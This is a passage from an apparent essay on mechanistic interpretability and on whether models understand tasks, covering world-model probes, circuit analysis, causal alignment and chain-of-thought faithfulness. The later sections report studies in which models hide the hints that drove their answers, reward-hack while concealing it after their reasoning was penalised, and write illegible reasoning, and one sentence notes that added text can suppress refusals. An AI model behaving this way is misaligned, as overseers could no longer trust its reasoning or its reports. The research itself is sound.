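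Because a probe can find information that a network does not use, they also changed the model's representation of the taxi's position. They chose pairs of intersections, each one move from the same destination but in different directions. When the taxi was at the first intersection, they subtracted that intersection's pattern from the activations and added the pattern for the second. In 93% of 200 trials, the model then chose the turn that would have been correct from the second intersection. It never did so without the change, and did so in only 8% of trials when they used the patterns of random intersections.

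To test whether the model also represents how streets connect the intersections, they inserted the pattern for one intersection, gave the model a turn to make, and measured which of 4,516 candidate patterns grew most. The pattern for the correct next intersection grew most for 77% of the 8,934 streets they tested and was among the top five for 93%.

The model needs more than a map to reach a destination. Beckmann and colleagues found a separate pattern, which they call a goal compass, that represents the direction of the destination. When they removed it, at least 99.5% of turns were still legal, but the model reached only 23% of distant destinations, down from 94%.

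### Why the taxi gets lost

The model represents thousands of intersections with only 1,600 numbers at each layer, so the patterns for different intersections overlap. The overlap does little harm while the signal for the taxi's true position is strong. When that signal weakens and other activity builds up, the pattern for a wrong intersection can become the strongest, and the model may choose a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is.

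Beckmann and colleagues tested this by pushing the model towards wrong intersections. With the strongest push, it chose an illegal turn 48% of the time, and every one of those turns would have been legal at the intersection it was pushed towards. This is the mistake we would expect from a driver who knows the streets but is wrong about where he is.

The tests that produced the strange map made such mistakes more likely. The median distance from origin to destination was 32 moves, compared with 9 in training. On the longer trips, the model could be 60 moves into a route and still at least 20 from its destination, which hardly ever happened in training. Only 5% of the test positions were like this, but they accounted for 57% of the illegal moves. In about half of all illegal moves, a wrong intersection had the strongest pattern. In most of the rest, the right intersection's pattern was still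 the strongest, but others interfered or the model was close to giving up. Removing the interference reduced the probability of an illegal turn by 63 to 90%, depending on the kind of failure.

Forced detours have a similar effect, because the turn the model considers least likely almost always leads away from the destination. Results on the same-place test also depended on the length of the trip. The model placed the taxi at the correct shared intersection in all 146 pairs of routes, including the 94 that failed the test. When the researchers kept the routes the same and changed only the destination, the score fell from 98% for the nearest destinations to 17% for the farthest.

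As a last check, they strengthened the pattern for the taxi's true position after every move. The share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, the share of successful trips in the detour test from 63% to 72%, and the same-place score from 52% to 69%. These gains support their explanation, but more than a quarter of the detour trips still failed.

Mistaking one intersection for another is often harmless, because the model gives similar patterns to intersections with the same legal turns. It can then use its record of recent positions to correct the mistake. On trips of about 30 moves, the researchers could read the current position with 99.8% accuracy before erasing that record and 14.8% accuracy afterward.

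Comparing averages did not reveal an accurate map in the two models trained on shortest routes. Only 13% and 17% of intersections in those models had patterns that identified them reliably, compared with 99.6% in the random-walk model. So the model that was best at finding the shortest route apparently had one of the worst maps. But the earlier probe had identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time in both shortest-route models, so comparing averages may have missed some of what they represent.

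### Whether the two studies disagree

Vafa and colleagues say a model has recovered the map only if, after every possible route, it allows exactly the continuations that the streets allow. Beckmann and colleagues use two conditions from philosophers who study representation: the model's internal states must correspond to the structure of the streets, and the model must use that correspondence to choose its moves. A model that has an accurate map but sometimes allows a move that the streets don't fails the first definition but can satisfy the second.

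They also disagree about why the routes were incoherent. The taxi study tested whether the model might have the right map but make occasional slips. The researchers relabelled random turns in correct routes, introducing errors as often as the model made them. The map they reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one than the map from the model's routes, so they rejected this explanation. But a driver who is wrong about where he is may continue sensibly from the wrong corner rather than slip at random. A program reconstructing the map would then have to add a street to that corner to keep his route connected. The random slips were therefore a poor imitation of the errors that Beckmann and colleagues found.

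Their account of the errors is better supported because it predicts which turns the model will make and which changes will help, but it may be incomplete. Vafa and colleagues also got strange maps when they used trips like those in training, so long distances cannot be the only cause.

A map may not amount to understanding if the solver cannot apply it reliably. Freeborn holds that understanding requires stable "bridge principles" connecting an internal model to its subject. The mechanism that locates the taxi plausibly provides part of this connection, and it is stable on short trips but not on long ones. On his account, the taxi model would therefore understand the streets only for short trips.

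The cause also matters for improving the model. If its map were wrong, it would have to relearn the streets, but if it has the right map and still gets lost, it might only need practice on longer trips. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes new models for the same task and changes the test by keeping its trips within the range of the training trips, so that trouble with long-distance planning is not mistaken for a faulty map.

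### An earlier case, Othello

In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues had already looked for this kind of internal model in transformers they trained on transcripts of the board game Othello, which list only the square each player chose. The models, known as Othello-GPT, nearly always predicted legal moves, and probes could read the position of the discs from the models' activations. Simple probes worked better when trained to detect "my discs" and "my opponent's discs" instead of black and white. A tester who assumed that the model represented the board as people do could have underestimated how well it tracked the game.

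Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to two versions of Othello-GPT that did about equally well on the older tests. The version trained on artificially generated games scored 98% on the same-place test, while the one trained on championship games scored zero. When the researchers replaced 10% of the moves with random legal ones, the first version still completed 97% of games legally, but the second completed only 5%. Champions presumably reach a narrower range of positions, so a model can predict their moves without learning how the whole board works. Similarly, the shortest-route models learned less about the streets than the random-walk model did.

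### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that predicts the movements of planets had learned Newton's law of gravitation. According to this law, the force between a planet and the sun is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

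The researchers reasoned that a model that had learned Newton's law should need only a few examples to learn to predict forces, so they trained theirs further on 1% of the true forces in our solar system. It predicted the rest badly. They then trained it on forces in thousands of other systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search did recover Newton's law from the predictions of a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, so the method could detect the law.

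The result is less surprising if we remember that Kepler could predict orbits from ellipses, with no idea of gravitational force. A solver can use all the past positions to work out the ellipse and then follow it. Newton's method needs only the last two positions. If r is now the planet's position relative to the sun, M is the sun's mass and the time step Δt is short, then

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM(Δt)² r(t)/|r(t)|³.

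The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that the original model also represented positions poorly. The researchers who trained it had divided each axis into 7,000 intervals and given each interval an arbitrary symbol, so the model had to learn which intervals were close together. The best simple probe of these symbols accounted for only 86% of the variation in position, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds of points. Without accurate positions, it would be hard for a model to calculate r, let alone the force. The information might exist in a form that this probe could not read, but the internal evidence here agrees with the failures in behaviour, whereas in the taxi model the two conflicted.

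Liu and colleagues then gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to make them more robust. These models learned to fit ellipses. When the researchers also restricted the models to the most recent positions, the models represented forces instead. How much of the past a model could use strongly affected which method it learned, but accurate predictions would not have been enough to identify the method.

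### Failures despite a sound procedure

Both the taxi model and a model with no map can produce an illegal turn. A model that contains a sound procedure can still fail any of the other conditions that Queloz and Beckmann set for understanding. It may never activate the procedure. For example, adding certain text to a dangerous request can stop a model from activating the mechanism that normally makes it refuse. The model may also apply the procedure wrongly, as the taxi model does when it uses its map from the wrong corner, or other mechanisms may have more influence on the output than the procedure does.

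The claim that a solver has a sound procedure despite its wrong answers is credible only if researchers find the procedure and show that strengthening it or correcting its inputs restores the right answers. Without that evidence, anyone could use the claim to excuse any failure.

*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) did this for models that had to balance brackets in programs. The line `print(str(str(str(123` needs four closing brackets. The seven language models in the study treat a run of one to four closing brackets as a single symbol, so a model has to choose the right number in one step. All seven were perfect when the line needed one or two, but every version of GPT-2 failed on every line that needed four.

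The researchers measured which number of brackets each attention head favoured. In CodeLlama-7b, a model for writing programs, one head was right almost 100% of the time for all four numbers, while the whole model averaged 96%. That head attended mainly to the first function name in the line, a sensible place to find brackets still open. Most other heads were reliable for only one number, and many raised the scores of both right and wrong answers.

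They then multiplied the output of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening ten heads raised accuracy from zero to about 100% on lines that needed three or four brackets. The researchers used known answers to choose the heads, but they tested them on new lines and used the same heads whatever the number of brackets, so they were not simply giving the model the answer.

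The evidence for a single sound procedure is weaker in GPT-2 XL than in CodeLlama. No head in GPT-2 XL was at least 70% accurate for all four numbers, so the improvement came from combining several partly reliable heads. The test lines also followed one template, and Rai and colleagues acknowledge that such artificial data may exaggerate the benefit.

A similar case comes from logic. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 Medium completes arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". Its early layers favour B, repeating the first premise. An attention head in a later layer lowers the score of B, the term the premises share, and other heads carry the remaining information to the end of the sentence, where the model answers C. Removing the heads in this circuit harmed performance, while keeping only those heads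 preserved it.

The circuit works whatever the letters stand for. But when the researchers used real words, they found signs that other heads, which carry knowledge about the world, interfered with the circuit. Queloz and Beckmann give the example of a model that is less likely to accept a valid argument that apples are institutions than a valid one that apples are fruits. They also cite a 2026 study of this interference by Valentino and colleagues.

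It is less clear whether the circuit itself amounts to a grasp of logic. Kim and colleagues tested it only on forms of argument that have a valid conclusion, so the model had to complete arguments but never reject one. In those cases, lowering the score of a shared term gives the right answer without checking that the conclusion follows.

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reports that both people and models judged logical arguments more accurately when the logic agreed with what they already believed. A teacher who suspected that a pupil's beliefs had misled him could set the same argument again with letters in place of the nouns. If the pupil then got it right, his first answer would be poor evidence that he could not follow the logic.

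## Networks that fit several explanations equally well

More than one procedure can explain the same measurements of a network, as the dispute about the clock and the pizza shows. Researchers who find one procedure often assume that no other would fit equally well. Even if they can record and change every activation, they can identify the process only if the evidence fits just one account of it, and several recent studies suggest that it may fit many.

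### Swapping one step of a calculation

Causal alignment is a demanding test of whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. Researchers pair each variable in the algorithm with part of the network and give both the same input. They then replace one variable's value with the value it would have for a different input, and make the corresponding replacement in the network. If the algorithm describes what the network does, both answers should change in the same way. The interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of swaps after which the answers agree.

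Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the test with a tiny network that decides whether two statements are both true. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are 1 for true and 0 for false. The proposed algorithm stores the first input as V₁ and the second as V₂, and answers "true" if both are true. The network has two internal units:

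h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

It answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is greater than zero, which gives the right answer for all four inputs.

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | False |
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | False |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

Suppose we pair V₁ with h₁ and V₂ with h₂. We start with the input (0, 1) and take the value of the first variable from (1, 1). In the algorithm, V₁ becomes true and V₂ was already true, so the output changes to "true". In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94. The result is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network still outputs "false" and the algorithm fails the test.

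The fault is in the pairing. The network's weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each unit carries a mixture of both. We can undo the rotation:

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = x₁

y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = x₂

If we pair V₁ with y₁ instead, the same swap changes y₁ from 0 to 1 and leaves y₂ at 1. Converting these back gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28, so the network now answers "true", as the algorithm does. The network's answer also matches the algorithm's for all the other swaps.

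In larger networks, Geiger and colleagues use training to find a suitable rotation. They tested a network whose task was to determine whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. The network aligned perfectly with an algorithm that first checks each pair and then compares the results. This is good evidence for that algorithm, but another might align just as well.

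### Thousands of explanations for four inputs

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two layers of three units and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They searched it in two ways.

In the first search, they ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed. They found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then tried to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logical operation such as "and" or "or", and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

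A single unit can have two interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0 when neither input is true, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are. The unit computes "or" if we treat both 1 and 2 as "on", but "and" if we treat only 2 as "on". Either choice limits how we can interpret later units, but many combinations of interpretations may still lead to the right answer.

The second search started with algorithms. "Exclusive or" can be expressed as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The researchers counted 56 such formulas that a network of this depth could carry out, and tested two of them. Both aligned perfectly with the network, and there were 159 ways to pair their variables with its units.

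The problem got worse in larger networks. Among networks for which the researchers found at least one explanation, increasing the size of each layer from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. This gives some hope for language models, which have to use the same parts for many purposes. But in a network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone had 3,209 circuits that worked.

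These totals exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits count separately even if they differ by only one unimportant connection. In my example, the unit with activations of 0, 1 and 2 is best described as counting the true inputs, and both interpretations follow from that. The search could not find this description because it allowed only two values for each unit. The finding that two different algorithms each align perfectly with the same network is harder to dismiss, because causal alignment is supposed to help researchers choose between algorithms.

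### A pairing that does the work itself

Geiger and colleagues used only rotations to pair variables with activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what would happen without that limit. In general, a pairing uses a reversible function φ to convert a layer's activations h into two sets of numbers, v and r. The numbers in v stand for the variable, and r contains everything else:

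φ(h) = (v, r)

To make a swap, researchers take v from one input and r from the other, then convert the result back into activations:

h\* = φ⁻¹(v from the second input, r from the first)

Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any reversible function, some choice of φ will perfectly align any algorithm for a task with any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is endless, as the possible sentences of a language do.
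- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- For every layer and every possible answer, some set of activations in that layer would lead to that answer.
- The network has room for all the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task correctly.

Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable for modern networks, though they acknowledge that the second and third can fail.

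The proof works because φ can be extremely complicated. Since the activations preserve all the information about the input, φ can recover the input, run the proposed algorithm on it and store the result in v. After a swap, φ⁻¹ can find activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm would now give. The pairing therefore does the calculation that researchers would attribute to the network, much as the rival theories in Anderson's argument decode a mental state, process it and encode the result.

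The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but in experiments Sutter and colleagues also aligned algorithms with networks that could not solve it. They tested Pythia language models on sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply the name "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and outputs the other person's name.

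With a complex φ, this algorithm reached an interchange accuracy of 100% on untrained models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet a complex φ gave nearly perfect alignment at every stage. With a φ limited to rotations and reflections, alignment roughly followed the model's accuracy and became nearly perfect only in the fully trained model. On the task with two pairs of objects, a complex φ reached over 80% on an untrained network, compared with about 50% for guessing.

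### Twenty circuits for one task

Simpler pairings would not remove every source of disagreement. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that could complete similar sentences about two people, without pairing the circuits with any algorithm. By their count, the model has about 32,500 connections between its parts. They tested each circuit by cutting all the connections outside it, and penalised later searches for reusing connections from circuits already found.

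Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, were both 100% accurate but had only 96 connections in common. Two random selections of those sizes would have about 46 in common. Across twenty searches, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy. Of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all of them. Even without the penalty, the circuits from twenty searches with random starting points had only 20 connections in common. Overlap was similarly low on tasks involving grammar and computer code.

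Chen and colleagues conclude that a task need not have a single mechanism and that each circuit is one of many ways the model can perform it. They still regard the circuits as meaningful because the connections in them affect the answers.

However, the 11 connections that the circuits share account for much of their accuracy. Those connections alone were over 90% accurate, and three of them alone reached 86.7%. In the full model, cutting any one of those three hardly mattered, but cutting any two lowered accuracy to about 31%. When the researchers removed all three from existing circuits, accuracy averaged only 52%, about the same as guessing between the two names. When they excluded all three from new searches, they found no circuit that was more than 80% accurate. The twenty circuits therefore look more like one small core with different supporting connections than twenty separate methods.

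Another result supports this view. When the researchers cut only the first of the two nearly separate circuits, accuracy fell to 46%, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. If the second circuit could do the task fully on its own, it should have been able to take over, unless other parts of the model interfered.

Chen and colleagues reply that the core is not essential if the task is split in two. They treated sentences in which the first person gives and sentences in which the second person gives as separate tasks, and found good circuits for each that used none of the three connections. So the model may need the core only to handle both kinds of sentence with one circuit.

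The amount of overlap also depends on what researchers compare. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared only the 5% of connections with the highest estimated influence on the answer. Circuits for different versions of the same task shared 30 to 66% of these connections on average.

Even a moderate number of alternatives affects what researchers can infer from a circuit. If they find a sound circuit for a task and then see the model answer similar questions without it, the model may be using another sound circuit. Queloz and Beckmann call it the localisation fallacy to conclude instead that the model is relying on an unsound shortcut.

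### Information that is present but unused

If an untrained language model produces different activations for every sentence, those activations contain the names and their order, and a sufficiently powerful probe could read them. The model has this information but cannot yet use it to decide who received the mango.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something. The part must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information to perform the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the thing. A successful probe establishes only the first condition. Testing the second requires an intervention, such as the change to the taxi model's internal position.

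A swap is a good test of whether the network uses a piece of information only if the pairing φ is reasonably simple. A complex φ can take information that the network does not use, compute the answer from it and insert that answer in a form that the later layers respond to. Swaps can mislead even when the pairing is simple. Méloux and colleagues discuss a warning by Makelov and colleagues that an intervention may activate a normally dormant pathway. The answer then changes as predicted, even though the network does not usually reach it through that pathway.

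A swap can also make it seem that a network has already calculated something when it only has the information to do so. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and compared several hypotheses about each layer. The hypothesis that the layer already contained the total was a perfect fit for every layer, even early ones where the numbers were still separate. This was because the part they swapped was large enough to carry all three numbers, and swapping all three also swaps their total. More specific hypotheses, such as that the model had added the first two numbers but not the third, were only partly accurate in the middle layers.

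Geiger and colleagues had found a way to check for this problem. They trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". Part of the model aligned perfectly with a variable for whether the first word implies the second. But they could divide that part into a representation of each word, so the model seemed to store the two words there rather than the relation between them. In the network that compared pairs of objects, they could not divide the representation of a match this way, which suggests that the network had already made the comparison.

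### Ways to narrow the choice

The most direct response to Sutter and colleagues' theorem is to allow only simple pairings, such as rotations. Besides avoiding the theorem, this restriction makes sense because if a rotation is enough to reveal a variable, later layers can probably read it easily too. But some networks may store information in more complicated ways. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small networks that do so when they repeat sequences of symbols, though they knew of no variable that a large pretrained language model stores this way. Sutter and colleagues suggest simple pairings for features that researchers have reason to think are stored simply, but see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in other cases.

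Requiring simple pairings does not solve the problem that Méloux and colleagues found, because their pairings were already simple and only divided the activations of small groups of units into ranges. Preferring the smallest circuit would not be enough either. The researchers point out that one extra unit is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation, and that choosing by size did not leave a single explanation in their experiments.

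Requiring an explanation to predict new cases also counters the theorem, since a pairing may be useless beyond the examples used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues tested their complex pairing on sentences with new names, it aligned poorly. Geiger, Harding and Icard make prediction central to their account of good explanation. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by first checking whether each pair matches, we would expect the child to manage arrows too, once the child can tell up from down. Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used variables located with simple pairings to predict how models would handle altered versions of a task.

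New cases could also help to distinguish between the GPT-2 circuits, if some of the circuits fail on other kinds of sentence. They help less with "exclusive or", which has only four possible inputs. All the explanations already give the right answer for all four, so investigators would have to find some other intervention for which the explanations predict different results.

Requiring evidence that the network uses what was found addresses a different problem. A probe may detect information the network ignores, or a circuit may work alone but play no part in the full model. Removing the circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact is a reasonable test of whether it matters. But if the answers do not change, the circuit may still contribute to the full model, because another circuit may have taken over when it was removed.

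Sometimes several explanations are true at once. A network might calculate "exclusive or" in two ways in different units, and GPT-2 may have several circuits for completing the same sentence. Explanations can also describe one process in more or less detail, as Marr's levels do. Pîslar and colleagues found that using different algorithms for different inputs described GPT-2's arithmetic more accurately than using a single algorithm. Accepting several explanations therefore makes sense for many of the circuits that Chen and colleagues found, and for some of the alternatives in the smaller networks.

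Geiger, Harding and Icard go further and accept the theorem's conclusion that, if any pairing is allowed, a network that meets the conditions implements every algorithm for its task. But they distinguish implementing an algorithm from being explained by it, and most of these algorithms would explain very little about the network's behaviour. This makes the theorem less alarming, although researchers still have to decide which explanations are good.

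Two explanations of a network can disagree about the same step, as when one holds that the network multiplies two coordinates and the other that it adds them. At most one can then be true, as Buller argued about rival programs. Méloux and colleagues suggest that people who only want to predict or control a network may not need to know which explanation is true. A hospital could use either one if both correctly predicted which scans a model would misread. But someone who wants to know how the model reached its diagnosis would still need evidence to tell them apart.

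## Whether written reasoning shows how a model got its answer

Many language models now write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading this text is much easier than tracing a circuit, which takes expert work and may leave several circuits that fit the evidence. If a model writes that it ruled out gallstones because the patient's scan was clear, a doctor can check that step. But the text is evidence of how the model reached its answer only if the model actually used that reasoning.

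### Why the written steps might matter

A language model makes one pass through its layers for each word or piece of a word it produces. If every step of a calculation needs the result of the step before, a model with L layers can do at most about L steps in one pass. Its output becomes part of its input, so producing n words or pieces of words allows roughly n × L steps.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that had to add 95, 86, 98, 42, 16, 63, 58 and 34. The model added them in pairs, wrote 181 + 140 + 79 + 92, then gave the total, 492. Once it had written the four subtotals, it could use them without working them out again, as a person does with scratch paper.

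An explanation written after the answer, like Haiku's account of adding 36 and 59, can't have helped produce it. Reasoning written before the answer could have, and in this respect it resembles thinking aloud, which is more reliable in people than explaining a decision later.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted a sentence into a model's reasoning that told it to leave an expected item out of its answer and gave a reason. For example, one sentence told the model to avoid Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name, and another because he was human and the model hated humans. The inserted reasons influenced the answers, but the models' later explanations did not mention this influence, so the explanations were unfaithful. However, the researchers wrote the inserted sentences, and a model may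 rely less on sentences it writes itself.

### Planting a hint

A model's reasoning may also leave out something that influenced the answer. Lanham and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who used the worked examples in a prompt to bias a model's answers. The model gave the answers the examples favoured, but its reasoning justified them on other grounds.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning should mention it. Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

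A few switches would happen even without the hint, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a question has four options, and a model that first chose an unhinted one switches to the hinted option 30% of the time and to the other two 4% of the time combined, or 2% each. Chance then probably explains about 2 of the 30 percentage points. It can't explain why the hint was missing from most of the reasoning.

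Chen's team also trained a model in six settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a high score. The model learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five of the settings it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases.

A model can mention a hint without relying on it. *Lie to Me* (2026) had three language models judge whether the reasoning showed that the hint was a reason for the answer. The judges had to answer no if the reasoning mentioned the hint only to question it or check it independently. This is a better standard than counting mentions, but the judges saw at most 4,000 characters of the reasoning, or about 700 words, so they would have missed an admission in the rest.

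*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It takes cases that fail the hint test, replaces all the reasoning with three dots and asks the model for the answer again. If the answer changes, the model was using the reasoning it had written.

Both tests can be right about the same case. Suppose a professor's remark leads a model to write an argument for option C, and the argument leads it to answer C. Removing the argument would change the answer, so the argument helped produce it. But a reader would not know why the model argued for C rather than B, and would wrongly expect it to argue for C if the professor had favoured B. The reasoning is incomplete rather than false, but the professor's influence, which it omits, may be what matters most to a doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis.

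### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model used its written reasoning at all. They gave a large Anthropic model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought for each question, averaging four sentences each. They then cut each chain off after the first sentence, after the second, and so on, and asked the model for an answer each time. If the answer after one sentence matched the answer after the full chain, the remaining sentences had probably made no difference.

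In another test, the researchers inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. The table shows the results for five of the eight sets. The last two columns give roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where they made the cut or inserted the mistake.

| Questions | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
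|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On easy science questions, the model nearly always gave the same answer whatever happened to its reasoning. On algebra problems, its answer depended heavily on the reasoning. More surprisingly, reasoning on the logic questions often changed the answer but hardly improved the score, so a model can evidently rely on its reasoning without becoming much more accurate.

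In one algebra problem, 30% of the imaginary Huhulians own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. When Lanham and colleagues changed 24% to 20% in the model's written reasoning, the model went on to calculate 6%. Since 6% was not an option, it chose 4.67%, which they describe as the closest option, although 7.2% is slightly closer. The calculation of 6% is more useful evidence than the final choice because, like Benny's .07, it is the particular error we would expect if the model was using the altered step.

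An unchanged answer is harder to interpret because the model may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) avoids this problem by cutting off everything after the corrupted step. It also records how the model's activations change along the chain and looks for the "reasoning horizon", the point where steps influence the answer most. Steps elsewhere in a long chain may contribute much less, even if the chain as a whole is necessary.

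Lanham and colleagues also tested two ways a model could benefit from writing out its reasoning without using the meaning of the words. Writing might simply give the model more time to compute, so they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. The dots did not improve accuracy on any set of questions. The wording might also carry hidden information, so they had another model, which had not seen the question, reword the reasoning. Accuracy stayed about the same. These results make both explanations unlikely for that model, but the researchers acknowledge that they had no independent way to know how it actually reached its answers.

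### When a model needs the steps

Whether a model uses its written reasoning depends largely on whether it can get the answer without it. Lanham and colleagues tested this with sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. The fewer the numbers, the more often a model gave the same total with and without written steps. On the same sums, written steps changed larger models' answers less often than smaller models' answers. The researchers also used eight sets of multiple-choice questions. On seven of them, written reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion weights more often than those of a model with 175 billion.

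The same chain of thought can be good evidence of how one model got its answer and poor evidence of how another did. If a model can add eight numbers in a single pass, its list of subtotals may only describe how such sums are usually done. If it can't, it must be using the text somehow to get the total. An investigator can check by asking for the answer without written reasoning. This check will become less useful for any fixed set of questions as models improve, because they will need written steps for fewer of them.

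A model solving a long problem may have to write down each intermediate result, but it does not have to write down that a professor's remark made it try one approach first. Written reasoning is therefore more reliable evidence of the steps in a calculation than of why the model preferred one plausible answer to another.

### Penalising what a model writes

Training can also make reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacks (ways of earning a high score without doing the task properly) accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. Figures for the run appear in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

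During the run, the model's use of words connected with hacking fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small, and Google did not release the resulting model.

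Despite the 61%, the model seems to have still mentioned most of its shortcuts at the end. Suppose it took 100 at the start and, judging by the signs in its solutions, 126 at the end. The number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. It seems to have left out more shortcuts and written much less about the ones it mentioned.

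At the start of Google's run, the model mentioned far more of its shortcuts than the model trained by Chen's team did. This may be because choosing a hinted option takes no planning, whereas a more complicated shortcut may be hard to carry out without writing about it. Penalizing the chain of thought also removes the usual grounds for trusting what remains of it. Before using a chain of thought as evidence, an investigator should find out whether it was ever scored during training.

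### Reasoning that people cannot read

Training that rewards only correct answers doesn't require the reasoning to be readable. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model it had trained this way, R1-Zero, mixed several languages in its reasoning. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language when it trained the model's successor, R1, which slightly lowered performance. Later that year, OpenAI and Apollo Research published reasoning from OpenAI's o3 in which words such as "overshadow" and "vantage" kept appearing where their usual meanings made no sense.

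Strange words in a model's reasoning might be a private code, a habit that training never removed, or a mixture of the two. Arun Jose examined 14 models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) and found that many wrote garbled reasoning followed by a clear answer. Accuracy fell by 53% when the models could use only the readable parts, which suggests that the garbled parts were useful. But when a model tried the same question repeatedly, its less readable attempts were no more accurate than the others. Removing passages also leaves gaps that might confuse a model even if the passages meant little. To test for a code, an investigator could replace each strange word with an ordinary one and see whether particular words change the answer in consistent ways.

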